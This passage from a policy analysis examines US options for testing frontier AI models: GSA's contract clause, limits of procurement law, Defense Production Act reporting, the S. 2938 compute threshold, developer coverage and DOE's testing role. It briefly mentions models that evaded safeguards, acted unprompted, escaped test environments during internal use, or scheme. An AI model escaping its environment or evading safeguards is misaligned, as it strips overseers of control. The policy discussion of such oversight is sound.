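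GSA's drafts show how companies would resist a flowdown. The March version made the main contractor responsible for any provider whose AI it used to perform the contract, even if that provider had signed nothing, according to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry. Over the summer, Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely agreed, and the final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. GSA also deleted its definition of an "LLM Developer" (LLM stands for large language model), as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

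Nvidia's principle makes sense for a clause about protecting data. A testing condition would need to reach the developer even if it doesn't handle government data, because only the developer can hand over an unreleased model. If a cloud company runs the model on its own servers, the developer may never receive government data, and a testing duty that followed GSA's current flowdown could miss the developer.

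Under GSA's rules, a new clause applies to new solicitations from its effective date, but contracting officers decide whether to add it to open solicitations and existing contracts, as GSA (2026) explained in an April memo. A condition that spread only through new awards and renewals would take years to reach every seller. GSA can speed this up for the Multiple Award Schedule, its standing catalog of commercial products and services, by offering the same change to all contract holders in a mass modification. Bradley (2026) describes a 60-day period for accepting a mass modification and advises companies to negotiate first. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reported in March that GSA would add the AI clause to all Schedule contracts in its next modification. GSA postponed this, and in October it planned to include the clause in an update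 scheduled for November 6.

### When a new version replaces the tested one

Developers replace their models several times a year, so a federal contract can easily outlast the version that CAISI tested. Requiring a new approval for every small update would leave agencies using older models than everyone else, but if updates never needed approval, a company could get a modest model approved and replace it with a much stronger one a month later. A workable rule would have to specify which changes trigger a retest, perhaps a new training run or a measured jump in a dangerous ability, and the May letter does not propose such a rule.

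GSA's clause treats model replacement as a question of service quality. Paragraph (i) requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to a new model alongside the old one before retiring or replacing the old one, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, by the technology blogger Zava (2026), recommends the paragraph as a pattern for private contracts, but also points out how much "reasonable efforts" weakens it. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available.

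GSA loosened its rule on model changes between drafts. In March it proposed requiring 30 days' notice before any planned material change. The final clause requires notice within seven days after the contractor identifies a change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes the model less accurate. That may be enough for an agency concerned about its own work, but it would not be enough for a system of approval before deployment, because the untested version would already be in use when the notice arrived.

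### What GSA may test

The clause applies when an agency buys a language model, or a product with one as a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. Most of the clause concerns that data. When the contract closes, the contractor must delete the data, including any model weights it has fine-tuned for the government. It must also report any material violation of the clause within 72 hours. For systems that act in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the intermediate actions, to the extent the system records them. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service.

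It also says the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. Paragraph (j) lets the government run its own benchmarks on the system as configured for government users, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

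This permits the government to test but falls far short of the condition proposed in May, because no agency has to run a benchmark before it buys. "Safety" and "other factors" are broad enough to include a test of weapons knowledge, but the agency would be testing a finished product with its safeguards on, usually after its public release.

CAISI has begun writing evaluation methods for federal buyers. It signed an agreement with GSA to support USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI models, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The two offices plan guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments", but deployment here seems to mean an agency starting to use a model, and NIST mentions no duty on developers. The methods are meant to measure performance, security and functionality in the tasks that government staff do.

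In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", so this administration has already used purchasing to influence how models behave. GSA's March draft of the clause turned the principles into contract duties, and a contractor that lost its contract for breaking them would have owed the cost of removing its system. The final version drops most of that and asks for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, although contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, as saying the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". An officer could verify a greenlight much more easily than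 a model's neutrality, but CAISI would still need a standard it could measure and defend, or the greenlight would end up as weak as the principles did.

### How far the procurement statute reaches

A president who imposed the condition without Congress would probably rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. The act lets the president prescribe policies "necessary to carry out" its provisions, and its stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system" for government purchasing. It does not mention product safety or AI, and courts have disagreed for decades about how closely a policy must relate to economy and efficiency.

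The leading case most generous to the president is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, from 1979. President Carter had denied large contracts to companies that exceeded his wage and price guidelines, which covered a company's whole business, including its non-government work. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the order because it saw a "sufficiently close nexus" between wage and price restraint across the economy and lower prices for the government. The court warned that its decision did not give the president unlimited power.

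Two of President Biden's orders have since divided the appeals courts. One, in 2021, required federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and the other set a $15 hourly minimum wage for people working on federal contracts. Several of the rulings were preliminary, but the judges explained their views of the act at length.

| Appeals court | Vaccine order | Minimum-wage order |
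|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Against the order (2022) | For the order (2025) |
| Sixth Circuit | Against the order (2023) | |
| Ninth Circuit | For the order (2023), a ruling the court later vacated as moot | Against the order (2024) |
| Tenth Circuit | | For the order (2024) |
| Eleventh Circuit | Against the order (2022) | |

The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the act concerns the efficiency of government purchasing and does not let a president improve how contractors run their own operations. The Fifth Circuit considered the vaccine order so economically and politically significant that the president needed clear permission from Congress, but it upheld the wage order just over two years later. One difference, in its view, was that the vaccine order governed the private choices of individual workers, while a wage rule governs the contractor. In January 2025, the Supreme Court declined to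 review the Tenth Circuit's ruling, and Trump revoked the wage order two months later, so the Supreme Court never settled that dispute.

How these rulings apply to AI depends on which models the president wants tested. Even the Sixth Circuit's narrow reading seems to allow an order that covers only the models agencies buy, because a buyer has an obvious interest in whether a product is secure and does what its operators tell it. The Ninth Circuit's wage ruling is a bigger obstacle, because the judges did not think the act's statement of purpose by itself gives the president power.

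The May letter suggests a broader condition. The group wanted testing before public release and recommended defining the duty by developer instead of by model, so a company might have to clear models that it never offers to an agency. *Kahn* supports this broader reach because Carter's guidelines also covered private business. The government could also argue that its networks run on the same software as everyone else's, so a released model that can break into that software will cost agencies money. A testing rule also avoids the Fifth Circuit's complaint about individual workers because it governs the company itself.

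Such a rule would be harder to defend because nearly all of its benefit would go to the general public. Biden's lawyers argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, and three courts found that an inadequate basis for what looked like a public health measure. A judge could see a rule about unpurchased models the same way, as safety regulation of an industry that Congress has so far chosen not to regulate. The narrow order would probably survive in most courts, while the broad one looks closer to even odds, depending on where the developer sued. But the narrow order would do less for public safety, because a developer could sell agencies last year's tested model and release this year's untested one to everybody else.

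### A condition written by Congress

Congress could settle the question of the president's power by putting the condition in a statute. It did something similar in Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which forbids agencies to contract with a company that makes substantial use of equipment from Huawei and certain other Chinese manufacturers, even if only for work unrelated to the government. A testing condition written the same way could plainly cover every frontier model a contractor develops. Congress could also define the greenlight, set a deadline for the reviewers and fund them, none of which an executive order can do reliably. A condition in a statute would also last longer. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in May that the next administration could easily reverse an order, and asked Trump to work with Congress on a statute and a permanent enforcement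 office in the Commerce Department.

No published federal clause yet makes frontier testing a condition of sale. The nearest existing law is in last year's defense authorization act, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy. Section 1513 calls for cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon adopts, and these will become requirements in the relevant contracts, according to an analysis on Lawfare. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* sets up a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses. The framework could eventually support a buying condition, but its stated purpose includes the "rapid development or procurement" of models, and the section makes the Pentagon, as the buyer, responsible for assessing them.

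This year's defense bill was unfinished in mid-October. The House had passed its version, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). LawAI, a legal research group, lists AI procurement among the subjects of the drafts, but its summary does not single out a testing requirement for frontier models. A House subcommittee's text included an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework", whose title suggests more interest in getting models to troops quickly than in holding them back. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that Section 803 of the House version would limit the contract clauses that the acquisition rules apply to commercial products. Frontier models are commercial products, so that provision could make it harder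 for the Pentagon to add a testing clause on its own. Negotiators could still put a testing condition in the final bill.

A separate Senate bill from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would place conditions on defense contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights, how they secure their models, and when those models have evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted, and certify every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report a national security incident, such as theft of weights, within 72 hours, and a material vulnerability or worrying behavior within seven days. Vincent describes no duty to submit a model for testing, but the bill would give the Pentagon regular reports of problems after release, which neither a greenlight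 nor S. 2938's program is designed to provide.

### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

The May letter pairs the contract condition with compulsory reporting because reporting can cover companies that don't sell to the government. Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from businesses, by regulation or subpoena, to administer the act or to study whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department regularly uses this power to survey manufacturers, which must respond. The group would limit AI reports to the areas of hacking and weapons that bear on national defense, which keeps the request close to the act's purpose.

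Biden's October 2023 order on AI set a recent precedent by using the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Hawley and Blumenthal later chose. Companies were to describe their training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule.

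Title VII would be useful mainly for finding out which models exist. CAISI cannot ask to evaluate a model it does not know about, and a contracting officer learns of a model only when someone offers to sell it. A report on every large training run would fill this gap, which also exists in S. 2938.

The government could use this power to require a company to disclose tests it had already run. It is doubtful that the government could also use it to make the company run new tests or hand its model to CAISI, and it could not use it to delay a release. Opponents of Biden's order thought even the reports went too far, because Congress wrote the power with factories and shortages in mind, and continuously supervising software developers is different from occasionally surveying an industry. The group's narrower version is easier to defend, though a court might still ask what study the reports were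 for. Most of the act is temporary, so the reporting duty would lapse if Congress failed to renew it.

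## Which developers and models each approach would reach

S. 2938 would impose duties on any company that makes, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The contract condition proposed in the May 2026 letter would instead cover companies that spend enough on frontier AI or earn enough from it, whatever the size of any one model.

### The arithmetic of 10^26

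The bill counts "integer or floating-point operations", which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The standard estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter afterward takes about four.

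The bill would not cover a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. It would cover a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the network's parameters for each token. *Thomson* (2026), a paper that calculates the compute of its own models under European Union rules, explains that the estimate for such models should include only the active parameters. This choice can determine whether the bill covers a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates 49 billion of them per token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives just under 10^25 operations, about a tenth of the threshold,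 while counting all of them gives about 3 × 10^26, about three times the threshold. The bill does not prescribe a method, but the lower figure is better because idle parameters require no arithmetic.

A developer can also calculate the number of operations from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it reaches in practice. 10^26 operations would take about 17,000 Nvidia B200 chips running for 100 days, based on the figures for that chip in *Thomson*. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $120 million.

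### How many models exceed it

The best public records of training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. As of May 2026, Epoch's data showed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

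The true number is probably higher, because most leading developers don't publish their training compute and Epoch cannot count undisclosed models. Money is also no longer much of an obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, or roughly 80 times the cost of the run described above.

Outside estimates are also too rough to settle the close cases. An older Epoch AI list, from mid-2025, put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 that includes the threshold. Even the estimates that Epoch marks as "confident" have a 90% error band of a factor of three in each direction, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, so a model with a confident estimate between about 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26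 could be above or below the threshold.

DOE would need the developer's own records to do better, but S. 2938 requires only developers of covered models to supply information. A company that put its model at 9 × 10^25 operations could refuse to show DOE its calculation, arguing that it had no duties under the bill. The bill gives DOE no express power to check the figure, so a court might have to decide whether the company was covered before DOE could see the evidence.

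### What counts as training

The bill covers a system that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations but does not specify which operations count as training. The words "trained using" probably exclude the computing a model does for its users after release, although the bill's definition of "computing power" includes resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" models.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is the most important unclear case. After a model learns to predict text in pretraining, it attempts tasks many times, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever worked. Early thresholds assumed that pretraining took about 99% of the compute, but by mid-2025 industry observers put later training at 10 to 20%, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). Dean Ball is the critic who called S. 2938 a federal veto point.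 If later training made up 15% of the total compute for the 500-billion-parameter model above, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^26, and the bill would cover the model.

A literal reading of the bill favors counting reinforcement learning, since it is plainly training. Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the clause in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, that expressly includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and material modifications in the total computing power, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains.

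Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count a run twice if it fails and restarts, whether to count the computing that generates artificial training data, and what to do about a model that keeps learning after release. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for a broad count because leaving out repeated and discarded work would let developers hide much of a model's development from regulators.

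The same paper would count the larger "teacher" model when a developer uses distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. S. 2938 does not mention distillation. The computing used to produce those outputs might count as part of the smaller model's training, but adding all the computing used to train the teacher would be a stretch. A small distilled model would therefore usually fall outside the bill, even if it inherited much of a covered model's ability.

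Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. A company that fine-tunes a covered model starts with one whose training already took more than 10^26 operations, so the modified version is over the threshold however little the company adds. Covering these versions makes sense for safety, because small changes can matter. *Thomson* reports retraining the values of one of its smaller models with about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, roughly a millionth of the bill's threshold, in 49 chip-hours. But a modest modification might also bring a small company under the bill, depending on how courts read the definition of a developer.

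### Ability that comes from running time

A compute threshold works best if training compute largely determines what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it has longer to work on a question, along with a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, although it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

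*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a system that samples many answers, reasons for longer or combines several models. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a hundredfold reduction would put many more developers below the compute threshold. Tools and supporting software also add ability without adding training compute, and a developer can run hundreds of small models together on one problem.

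GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI got more from later training, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, but it was below the threshold if the older estimate for GPT-4.5 was right. Epoch expected GPT-5's successor to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so the drop may have been temporary.

Better methods also let other developers catch up with less compute. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with a tenth of the compute set as the bill's threshold, and judged it to be about three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Under S. 2938, the government could learn early what kinds of danger to expect, but half a year later a model that DOE had no power to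 test might have the same abilities as the ones it had tested.

### Why DOE could not change the definition alone

The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition by rule, but it takes effect only if "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law". This requires a majority in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The bill does not provide a fast vote or a filibuster exemption, so the resolution would normally need 60 Senate votes to proceed.

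Congress could already change the threshold without this clause, which only gives DOE a formal way to propose a new definition to Congress. The sponsors probably wanted to keep DOE from expanding its own reach, since the definition determines who faces the release ban and the daily fine. Republicans in Congress have long wanted to require congressional approval for every major federal rule through the proposed REINS Act.

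The drawback is that the Act's coverage would be slower to change than the EU's. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself to account for more efficient algorithms and hardware, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, and the EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model that poses systemic risk, according to CSIS. DOE could not change the Act's threshold itself or designate a smaller model. If it found a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, it could report this to Congress and ask the developer to cooperate voluntarily.

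DOE would also be unable to raise the threshold if it covered too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from 61 in a conservative scenario to 528 in an aggressive one. These counts exclude variants of the same base model, which DOE might have to treat separately. The forecast now looks high for the near term if the count of three is roughly right, but S. 2938 would run for seven years.

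Developers supply materials only on request, so DOE could manage its workload for a while by choosing which models to examine closely. For example, it could ask for the weights of five models and send the other developers a short questionnaire. Every developer would still have to "participate", though, and a small company might have to hire lawyers to find out what that requires.

### Who counts as a developer

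A "covered" developer is a person or company that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a model above the threshold "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". This includes taking steps to start a training run, although the bill's power over a partly trained model is uncertain.

Any one of the activities in the Act's definition, such as coding or owning a model, is enough to make someone a developer. A contractor that writes part of the code may qualify, and so may an investor that buys a laboratory and its models. A cloud company that only rents out chips does not seem to qualify, because it neither makes nor owns the model. Ordinary users don't qualify either.

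The word "owns" is hard to apply to an open-weight model, because thousands of companies may hold copies under a license without owning the model in the usual sense. Hosting platforms make money from such copies. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* expected Databricks and other major platforms to offer Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its weights were released. The bill defines deployment as something a covered developer does, so if a host is not a developer, the release ban does not apply to it.

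The Act does not define "substantially modifies." The term could mean a large change in ability, a large amount of further training, or the removal of safeguards. A bank that uses a developer's online service to fine-tune a model on its own documents probably wouldn't expect to have any obligations to DOE, and sensible guidance would exclude it. But a company that removed the safeguards from an open-weight model might have made a much more important change with less computing.

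### What counts as deployment

To "deploy" a model is to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access" to it "outside the custody of the developer". The definition names open-source release, so publishing the weights for free counts. Selling access through an app or website should also count, even if the model runs on the developer's own servers. A developer might object that such a model never leaves its custody, but that reading would exempt most of the industry, and it fits poorly with the words "release" and "sell".

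The bill's definition of deployment sets no minimum number of users, so giving a few companies early access would also count. A developer would have to comply with S. 2938 before giving a model to the "trusted partners" in the White House's framework. Read literally, S. 2938 would also require compliance before a developer sends a model to an independent evaluator such as METR, even though the bill is meant to encourage independent testing. An exemption for safety testing would fix this.

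Under the Act, purely internal use is not deployment, so a laboratory could use its best model to write code, run experiments and train the next model without breaching the release ban, even if it had refused to cooperate with DOE. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. This year's escapes from test environments involved models in internal use, as the Cato Institute noted, so the risk begins before public release.

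The duty to participate may still apply, because it depends on being a covered developer, and that definition does not mention deployment. But the definition does include the phrase "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", so a company that never sells access could argue that its model is a private tool. DOE could answer that a model is in use in commerce if it writes the code for products sold across the country. Courts generally read the phrase broadly, so DOE would have the better argument, but Congress could avoid the dispute by mentioning internal use in the bill.

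### Covering companies by money

Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended a different test in its May letter. It would cover developers that spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the preceding 12 months. It would also cover frontier model developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI products and services. Both totals would include affiliates, so that a company could not avoid coverage by splitting itself up.

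The spending figure is close to the cost of a single run of 10^26 operations at the assumed $3 an hour. The two tests might therefore cover many of the same companies today, but they would diverge as chips improved and the same run cost less each year. A company could then exceed 10^26 operations while spending well under $100 million. A company could also spend $100 million on several models that each used fewer than 10^26 operations, and the spending test would cover it but S. 2938 would not.

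The letter relies on Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their first reason is that a model's training compute is becoming a worse guide to what it can do. A spending threshold would keep covering the leading companies even if their next advance came from reinforcement learning, more computation at run time or a method not yet invented.

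They also think that many of the risks come from the company as a whole rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or combine two models that are harmless separately. Testing one model would not reveal any of these problems. They compare AI developers to banks, which governments regulate as companies because financial products change quickly and a failure in the bank's processes can make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a medicine does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

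A company threshold also avoids having to decide which updates count as a new model. The paper suggests requiring reports at regular intervals and before major decisions, instead of for each new model. Legislators would also find companies' budgets easier to follow than changes in training methods.

Basing coverage on whether a model has shown a dangerous ability would give developers a reason not to look for one, according to the paper. It would also require agreement on how to measure dangers that experts still dispute, even though one purpose of regulation is to learn about them.

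These arguments are persuasive about who should have duties, but they help less in deciding what the government should test, because a tester still has to examine a particular version of a particular system. The paper takes no position on which requirements a law should impose, and it offers its sample threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research and development only as an illustration. The letter uses the idea for a stricter purpose, deciding who must get a greenlight, which again raises the question of which updates need one.

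Both of the letter's thresholds apply only to developers of "frontier models", a term the letter does not define. A company could report that most of its computing went to ordinary models, or to research that never became a product. A company that owns its chips would also need a rule for valuing their use, because it pays no rent for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company might split its spending among several legal entities to avoid regulation. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms at the frontier. This seems right for the largest companies, but it barely addresses a group of independent laboratories that share a model.

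The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the threshold. The paper concedes that its approach might then be inadequate and that it has no very good answer. It proposes keeping special rules for the largest developers, whose models would still pose new risks, and spending heavily on making infrastructure harder to attack. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, has made a related complaint, warning that compute-cost thresholds can catch harmless systems and miss smaller models with real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

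The objection about smaller developers is strong in 2026, but it also applies to S. 2938. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute was a tenth of the bill's threshold. A spending threshold might cover a few more foreign developers, because it counts each developer's total spending on frontier training. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in one recent year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But a tenth of a leading American company's budget can still exceed $100 million.

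### Five developers under both approaches

The table shows which developers and models each approach would reach if S. 2938 became law as written and the government separately adopted the contract condition in the May letter. The first, second and fifth developers have models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exceed the letter's money thresholds.

| Developer | Statutory mandate (S. 2938) | Contract condition |
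|---|---|---|
| Large lab that sells to agencies | Reached | Reached |
| Large lab that does not sell to agencies | Reached | Escapes |
| Foreign developer of open-weight models | Escapes below 10^26; covered on paper above it | Escapes unless its models enter federal contracts |
| Company that modifies a covered model | Reached if the change is "substantial" | Usually escapes unless it is large and sells to agencies |
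| Lab that keeps its best model in-house | Escapes the release ban; may have to participate | Escapes for that model |

The second row shows the clearest advantage of a statute. A laboratory that gave up federal sales might still be subject to the contract condition if a cloud company resold its model to an agency and had to get the laboratory's cooperation. The laboratory could avoid that by prohibiting resale to federal agencies.

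Kimi K3, from the foreign developer Moonshot, is roughly comparable to Anthropic's Fable, according to Fortune (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. By the standard formula for training compute, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. K3 is therefore probably well below the threshold, in which case S. 2938 would not require Moonshot to do anything.

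The bill's text would cover a later Chinese model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because its definition of a developer is not limited to American companies and "foreign commerce" includes trade with the United States. But the developer could publish the weights abroad, where DOE would have little power over it, and American hosts could offer the model without becoming developers. The contract condition would matter only if someone tried to sell the model, or a product containing it, to an agency. The seller could lose the contract, but everyone else could still get the weights.

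A company that modifies models can have very different duties depending on which model it starts with. Fortune reported that Cursor, an American maker of coding software, used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent Composer 2. If training the Kimi model took fewer than 10^26 operations and Cursor's further training did not push the total over that threshold, S. 2938 would not apply to Composer 2. If Cursor had made the same changes to a model above the threshold, it could have become a covered developer, with the same duties as the company that trained the original.

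The contract condition would treat these two versions alike, since it depends on Cursor's own spending and revenue. But the letter leaves unclear whether a company counts as a "frontier model developer" if it earns $500 million a year from products built on other developers' models but trains very little itself. If it does not count, an agency could buy a heavily modified version of an approved model that nobody had tested since the changes.

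A laboratory that keeps a model secret is in some ways the hardest case for both approaches. It could sell agencies an older, approved model and use a much stronger one for its own research. The stronger model would not need the proposed greenlight, which is for release. But Americans for Responsible Innovation listed "high impact internal deployment" among the subjects the government might review, and its proposed reports under the Defense Production Act could at least reveal that the model existed. The letter also recommended incident reporting whether or not a model had been released. It called release gates "necessary but insufficient", citing unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos.

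S. 2938 could give DOE more leverage over this laboratory than the release ban suggests. If the internal model makes the laboratory a covered developer, DOE can request the model's weights. If the laboratory refused, it would be out of compliance and, on the literal reading described earlier, could not lawfully release any other covered model. Losing the right to release models would matter much more to a laboratory that sells frontier models to the public than to one that planned to make all its money by using its models itself, though the latter would still risk the daily fine for refusing to participate.

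## Which agency would do the testing

S. 2938 would assign testing to DOE, while the May 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation relied on NIST and CAISI. The June 2026 order gave the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency.

### What DOE already has

DOE maintains the country's nuclear weapons through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the department. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and has since relied heavily on computer simulation, so DOE owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, including classified ones. Its 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill from Senator Manchin's office.

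The department also holds the relevant secrets. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone produces it, so a model's correct answer about a bomb might be secret. DOE can test for such answers in buildings and on computers it already guards, which would also help protect any weights that developers hand over.

NNSA has already tested a frontier model. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model, in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it for nuclear purposes such as weapons. It did this in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

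Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that NNSA and Anthropic started to build a safeguard after about a year of red-teaming. NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as harmful or benign. Because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts and NNSA checked the labels.

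The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms, and was 96.2% accurate overall. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were about weapons. Such conversations are rare in ordinary use, so the test was a poor guide to how often the classifier would flag innocent users. When Anthropic ran it on real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second step, which reviewed flagged conversations together, corrected these mistakes.

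This is good evidence that DOE can supply knowledge developers lack, in a form they can use, but weaker evidence that it could run the program in S. 2938. Anthropic's account gives no results from the red-teaming, so outsiders cannot tell how much nuclear help Claude offered. The work also covered only one danger, at a company that had volunteered. DOE's expertise extends beyond nuclear weapons, since several national laboratories study biological threats and attacks on power grids, but a weapons laboratory has no obvious advantage in detecting whether a model schemes.

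### The 2024 Department of Energy AI Act

Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, wanted DOE to evaluate AI risks before Hawley and Blumenthal proposed it. Their Department of Energy AI Act, introduced on July 10, 2024, would have created a central AI program in DOE, required AI risk evaluation and provided $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. A committee sent the bill to the full Senate, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

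The 2024 bill, which AGORA classifies as applying mainly to the government, would have given DOE $12 billion in total and left developers largely alone, whereas S. 2938 would place heavy duties on developers and give DOE no money. The earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 4664* (2024), also combined risk evaluation with a much larger aim, described in its title as a program "to promote the use of artificial intelligence" in DOE's missions.

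### DOE as a promoter of AI

That larger aim is now DOE policy. The Genesis Mission combines the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI to speed up research, and DOE's page *Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a way to "secure technological leadership". In December 2025 DOE announced agreements with 24 organizations interested in working on the mission (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The list in insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) includes OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, whose models DOE might have to test, and the chipmaker Nvidia.

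The laboratories best placed to run classified tests are deeply involved in the $5 billion Genesis Mission. Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, will lead 13 of its projects, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). Their scientists would evaluate products from companies whose help they want for their own research. People who use frontier models every day are likely to write better tests of them. But the Department of Energy has promised scientific breakthroughs with these models, so it would be reluctant to report that one of them is dangerous.

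Congress has split an agency with conflicting roles before, and part of that agency later joined DOE. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it, largely because critics thought the two roles were incompatible. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing. The research and weapons work went to an agency that became part of DOE in 1977, so DOE inherited the commission's role in developing nuclear technology.

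The conflict of interest would matter less under S. 2938 than under a law requiring government approval, because DOE would have no power to approve or reject models. DOE could still favor a partner by writing a lenient report, leaving awkward questions out of its requests, or recommending weak rules to Congress. Because the testing would be classified, few outsiders could compare DOE's conclusions with the evidence.

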